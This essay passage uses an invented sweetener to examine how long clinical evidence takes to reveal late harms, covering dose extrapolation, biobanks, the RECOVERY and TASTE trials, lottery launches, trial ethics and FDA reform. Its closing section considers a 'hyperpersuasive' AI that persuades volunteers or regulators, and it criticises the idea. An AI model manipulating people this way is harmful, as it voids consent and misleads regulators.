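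Short-lived animals age faster. If a harm takes the same share of a lifetime to appear in every species, ten years in a person correspond to four to five months in a rat. Researchers can't assume this for a new compound, because some processes may depend on the number of years rather than the share of a lifetime. Fast-growing organisms help more with routine laboratory work. McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, an essay on Amodei's forecast, mentions a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes, about twice as fast as the usual laboratory species. Using it could take a day or two off many experiments, but bacteria have no organs, so they can't show whether a compound damages the kidneys.

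Higher doses make a rare harm common enough to see in a small number of animals, but it is hard to work out from them how much harm the ordinary dose does. Suppose a hundred times the ordinary dose damages the kidneys of every rat. If harm rises in proportion to dose, the ordinary dose would harm 1% of the rats. If the body copes completely with small amounts, the ordinary dose would harm none. If a tenth of the high dose is enough to harm every rat, the figure could be 10%. Tests at several doses would narrow this down, but measuring an effect as small as 1% directly takes thousands of animals, and the result might not hold for humans.

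### Measuring the same people more often

More frequent tests can reveal a slow change sooner. Suppose a single test of kidney filtration typically has a random error of 5 ml a minute. The table shows how precisely different testing schedules would measure one person's yearly loss of filtration.

| Schedule | Typical error in the yearly loss |
|---|---|
| Two tests, five years apart | 1.4 ml a minute |
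| Monthly tests for five years | 0.4 |
| Daily tests for one year | 0.9 |

Sixty tests over five years measure the rate of filtration loss more precisely than 365 tests in one year, because making the study five times as long cuts the error to a fifth, which would otherwise take 25 times as many tests. In the invented example, affected users lose an extra 0.5 to 2 ml a minute each year, so monthly tests would identify many of them, along with people losing filtration for other reasons.

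Wearable sensors collect data continuously and cost little per reading. They measure heart rate, movement and sleep well, and some measure blood sugar. A watch might detect a disturbed heartbeat on the first night someone takes a new drug, but it would not detect kidney scarring.

Stored samples are useful for a different reason, as the US military's serum archive showed with the Epstein-Barr virus. A biobank (a large collection of such samples) started today would contain no information about a late effect for years, but each year of delay would lose samples that no future system could recover.

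### Tossing the coin in ordinary care

Frequent tests and stored samples are most useful when people are randomly assigned to take the compound or not. Randomised trials can be much faster and cheaper than they usually are.

In early 2020 doctors did not know whether steroids helped people with severe Covid. Many guidelines advised against them, and practice varied widely. The British RECOVERY trial began recruiting nine days after its researchers submitted the protocol, according to *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*. Between 19 March and 8 June it randomised 11,303 patients in 176 hospitals, including 6,425 in the comparison of the steroid dexamethasone with usual care. The researchers announced the result on 16 June, 89 days after recruitment began. These figures come from *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective*.

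*Dexamethasone in the Treatment of COVID-19* reports that 29.3% of ventilator patients given dexamethasone died within 28 days, compared with 41.4% of those given usual care. The drug therefore prevented about one death for every eight ventilator patients treated. Patients who did not need oxygen did not benefit.

Buccheri, James and colleagues (2025), in *Large simple randomized controlled trials*, explain how the trial moved so quickly. Patients got a three-page leaflet, and staff could train themselves in 20 minutes. Hospitals filled in a one-page form when a patient joined and another at the end, and the researchers got the rest of the data from more than 40 national datasets. By April 2023 the trial had randomised over 48,000 people and produced 13 results that changed practice.

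A Swedish trial called TASTE went further and was run through an existing registry of heart patients. Doctors could randomise a patient within seconds while preparing to open a blocked artery. In under three years, 7,244 patients took part, and the trial showed that sucking out the clot first, a routine step at the time, did not reduce deaths. Earlier research using the same registry had only observed which stents doctors chose. Patients with a new kind of stent seemed more likely to die, even after adjustment for differences between patients, and its use in Sweden fell from about 60% to 15%. Long-term randomised trials did not confirm the danger.

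RECOVERY was quick partly because its endpoint was death within 28 days. For the sweetener, the same methods would shorten recruitment and make twenty years of follow-up cheap, since the health service would record kidney disease anyway. They would also make very large trials realistic. A Danish trial randomised 332,438 older people to two kinds of flu vaccine over three winters, according to *Vaccine Clinical Trials*. Its 12,477-person pilot took about seven weeks to enrol, and *Relative Effectiveness of High-Dose Versus Standard-Dose Influenza Vaccination Against Hospitalizations and Deaths* reports that everyone gave written consent.

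### Releasing a new product by lottery

New products often reach some areas before others. If a lottery decides the order, the launch becomes a randomised experiment. In 2008 Oregon had too few openings in its public health insurance programme, so it drew names. Economists could then compare the winners with the losers.

A lottery could split 200 towns into two halves, with shops in the first 100 allowed to sell the sweetener immediately and shops in the rest made to wait three years. In years 11 to 13 after the launch, only the early towns would have extra kidney disease. If 40% of people started using the sweetener as soon as they could, 0.87% of people in the early towns would develop the disease in those three years, compared with about 0.75% in the later towns. Detecting that difference would take about 87,500 people in each half, plus more to allow for differences between towns.

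A three-year delay at the start could produce a randomised result in year 13 without anyone having to enrol. A one-year delay could produce one in year 11, but would need about 264,000 people in each half.

People in the late towns could spoil the comparison by shopping in the early ones, and they would know which group their town was in. The manufacturer would also lose sales. Deliberately delaying a drug that saved lives would be hard to defend unless there was not enough for everyone, in which case a lottery might be the fairest way to share it.

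### A study for the sweetener

On the day the sweetener went on sale, a superintelligent system might also order a more precise study. It would invite 130,000 adults who already use sweeteners and intend to switch to the new one. A public lottery would assign half of them to the new sweetener and half to an older one that hardly enters the blood, and all of them would receive their sweetener in unmarked sachets.

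The groups have to be this large because people don't stick to instructions for decades. If 30% of the first group give up the new sweetener early on and 10% of the second group start buying it, the difference in use between the groups falls from 100 percentage points to 60. The study then needs 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many people, which raises the earlier figure of 23,400 per group for an answer in year 12 to 65,000.

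Volunteers would give blood and urine regularly, and the researchers would freeze part of every sample. The researchers would track every illness in the volunteers' health records, not just kidney disease. They would also ask permission to follow any children born during the study, because the main harm from DES appeared in the daughters of women who took it while pregnant.

| Time | What the researchers would know | What they would not know |
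|---|---|---|
| 1 year | how the body handles the sweetener; common side effects; serious quick reactions, unless they affect fewer than about 1 user in 17,000 | anything about late kidney disease |
| 5 years | 10.7% of the sweetener group have lost a lot of filtration, against 10.1% of the other group: a clear warning | how many of them will become ill |
| 10 years | a wider gap in filtration | the effect on kidney disease itself, as there are still no extra cases |
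| 12 years | about 420 cases since year 10, against 340: probably enough to establish harm | the size of the effect, except roughly |
| 20 years | the sweetener adds about 1 percentage point of risk, give or take 0.3 | effects that begin later still |

The year-five result depends on the assumption that the damage shows up in filtration. If it didn't, the first sign would come in year 11 or 12. By year 12 the new sweetener would have caused about 90 cases in the first group, and the system could search those people's frozen samples for something that had changed years before they fell ill. If it found such a marker, it could test everyone else who used the sweetener for it, and the next compound that worked in the same way might take three years to judge instead of twelve.

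### What researchers may ask of people

Researchers are not allowed to give people something they suspect is harmful if those people get nothing in return. So the more convincing a superintelligent system's prediction that the sweetener damages kidneys, the harder it is to justify a trial to check that prediction.

The study above avoids part of this problem by recruiting people who would use the sweetener anyway. Half of them end up using less than they otherwise would have. The same idea works for pollutants. Adding a suspected poison to a town's water would be unethical, but researchers could offer filters to a random half of the homes whose water already contains it.

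An independent committee would still have to review the results as they came in. If the year-five figures showed clear harm, the committee would probably stop the supply of the new sweetener. The volunteers would be better off, but the researchers would learn only the effect of five years' use followed by fifteen years without it. They could never fill in the last row of the table, though regulators rarely need that row once they have good reason to act.

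Researchers would also have to tell volunteers about the suspected kidney damage, and some people would decline or drop out because of it. People who decline before random assignment make the remaining volunteers less typical, but the comparison between groups stays fair. Dropouts after assignment can bias that comparison, particularly if people leave because they feel unwell.

Privacy becomes a greater concern as the system gets better. A volunteer who gives blood today can't know what a superintelligence will be able to learn from it in 2045, which might include illnesses that the volunteer's relatives would rather not know about. Strict limits on access would reduce that risk but might also prevent useful searches. The Swedish heart registry lets patients leave at any time, and a twenty-year study would need to give volunteers at least that right.

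Recruitment may be easier to improve. Fewer than 5% of American cancer patients receive treatment in a trial, although more than 70% are willing to, according to *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan from the US health department. The reasons it gives include travel, cost, strict entry rules and doctors' lack of time, and a good AI could help with most of these.

### Faster first trials in Australia and America

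In *Clinic-in-the-Loop*, Teslo argues for many more small, early trials in people, because they teach researchers things that cells and animals can't. The main example is CAR-T therapy, in which doctors take a patient's immune cells, alter them to attack cancer and put them back. The first versions killed tumour cells in the laboratory but did little lasting good in patients. Trials with fewer than ten people each showed that this was because the altered cells soon dwindled, even though they recognised the cancer. Researchers added a second activation signal, and in a patient in a 2011 study the cells multiplied more than a thousandfold. In a later trial of children and young adults with a relapsed leukaemia, 82% went into complete remission.

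A superintelligent system would probably learn a great deal from a thousand short trials about effects that appear within weeks or months, and its predictions about how new compounds behave in the body would improve. It would learn much less about effects that appear only in the second decade of use.

Australia makes early trials easier to start. Teslo explains that an ethics committee there reviews the science and safety, and the researchers then only have to notify the regulator, who can still inspect or stop the trial. In America, the regulator and an ethics committee both review the trial. People in the industry told Teslo that Australian trials start about twice as fast, though this comes from informal interviews.

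According to the American plan, companies take an average of 380 days between asking for a first meeting with the FDA and applying to begin a trial. The FDA then has 30 days to object, and ethics review and contracts can add up to 13 months. Australian trials can begin within 70 days of the final protocol. It would be unfair to count the 380 days, since Australian researchers also have to prepare their data, but 13 months for ethics review and contracts is still much longer than 70 days.

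The FDA (2026) opened its Expedited IND Pilot to applications in September. An IND is the application to test a new drug in people. Companies in the pilot work with outside research institutions and submit their INDs in parts, so the agency can point out problems early. Ethics committees are supposed to review the protocol at the same time as the FDA, instead of afterwards. Nguyen, in *An Express Lane To Clinical Testing?*, reports that the FDA aims to choose the pilot's participants by 18 December 2026, so there are no results yet.

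The National Center for Health Research's *Expedited Investigational New Drug (IND) Pilot Program* (2026) opposes the pilot as the FDA proposed it, but accepts that outside experts could improve applications. In *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays* (Bilodeau, 2026), Francisco Beca of the AI trial company QuantHealth says that "regulatory speed does not necessarily equate to scientific success", because companies often design trials badly.

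These reforms mostly affect the time before the first volunteer takes a dose. If the sweetener were a drug, they could cut at most the two years of preparation from its 23-year trial. Two less prominent parts of the American plan would help a long study more. The FDA is considering a rule under which one ethics committee would review a trial for all its sites, and it is working on guidance for randomised trials within routine care, the approach RECOVERY used.

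### Whether AI will loosen the institutions

Some people in the AI industry expect these institutional delays to disappear by themselves. *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (Teslo, 2026) describes a dinner with someone from an AI lab who thought working on trial regulations was a waste of time because AI would soon be "hyperpersuasive".

Teslo replies that better technology has not removed such obstacles before. Trials still take about seven years and more than a billion dollars per drug, and the cost of bringing a drug to market has roughly doubled every nine years since the 1950s, despite enormous scientific progress. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an AI could negotiate a contract with a hospital or answer an ethics committee's questions overnight, which earlier technology such as DNA sequencers could not do.

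The law firm Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026) argues that AI cannot close the gap with other countries under the FDA's existing framework, because that framework causes the delay. That may be right, but officials could also use AI to design a better framework. A superintelligent system seems quite likely to help cut the time between a finished protocol and the first patient from months to weeks.

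Persuasion is a worse way to save time than doing the paperwork faster. A system that could persuade anyone to do anything could get volunteers to join a trial, but their consent would then mean very little. It could also persuade a regulator to approve the sweetener years earlier, without any trial, but nobody would know any more about what the sweetener does to kidneys.
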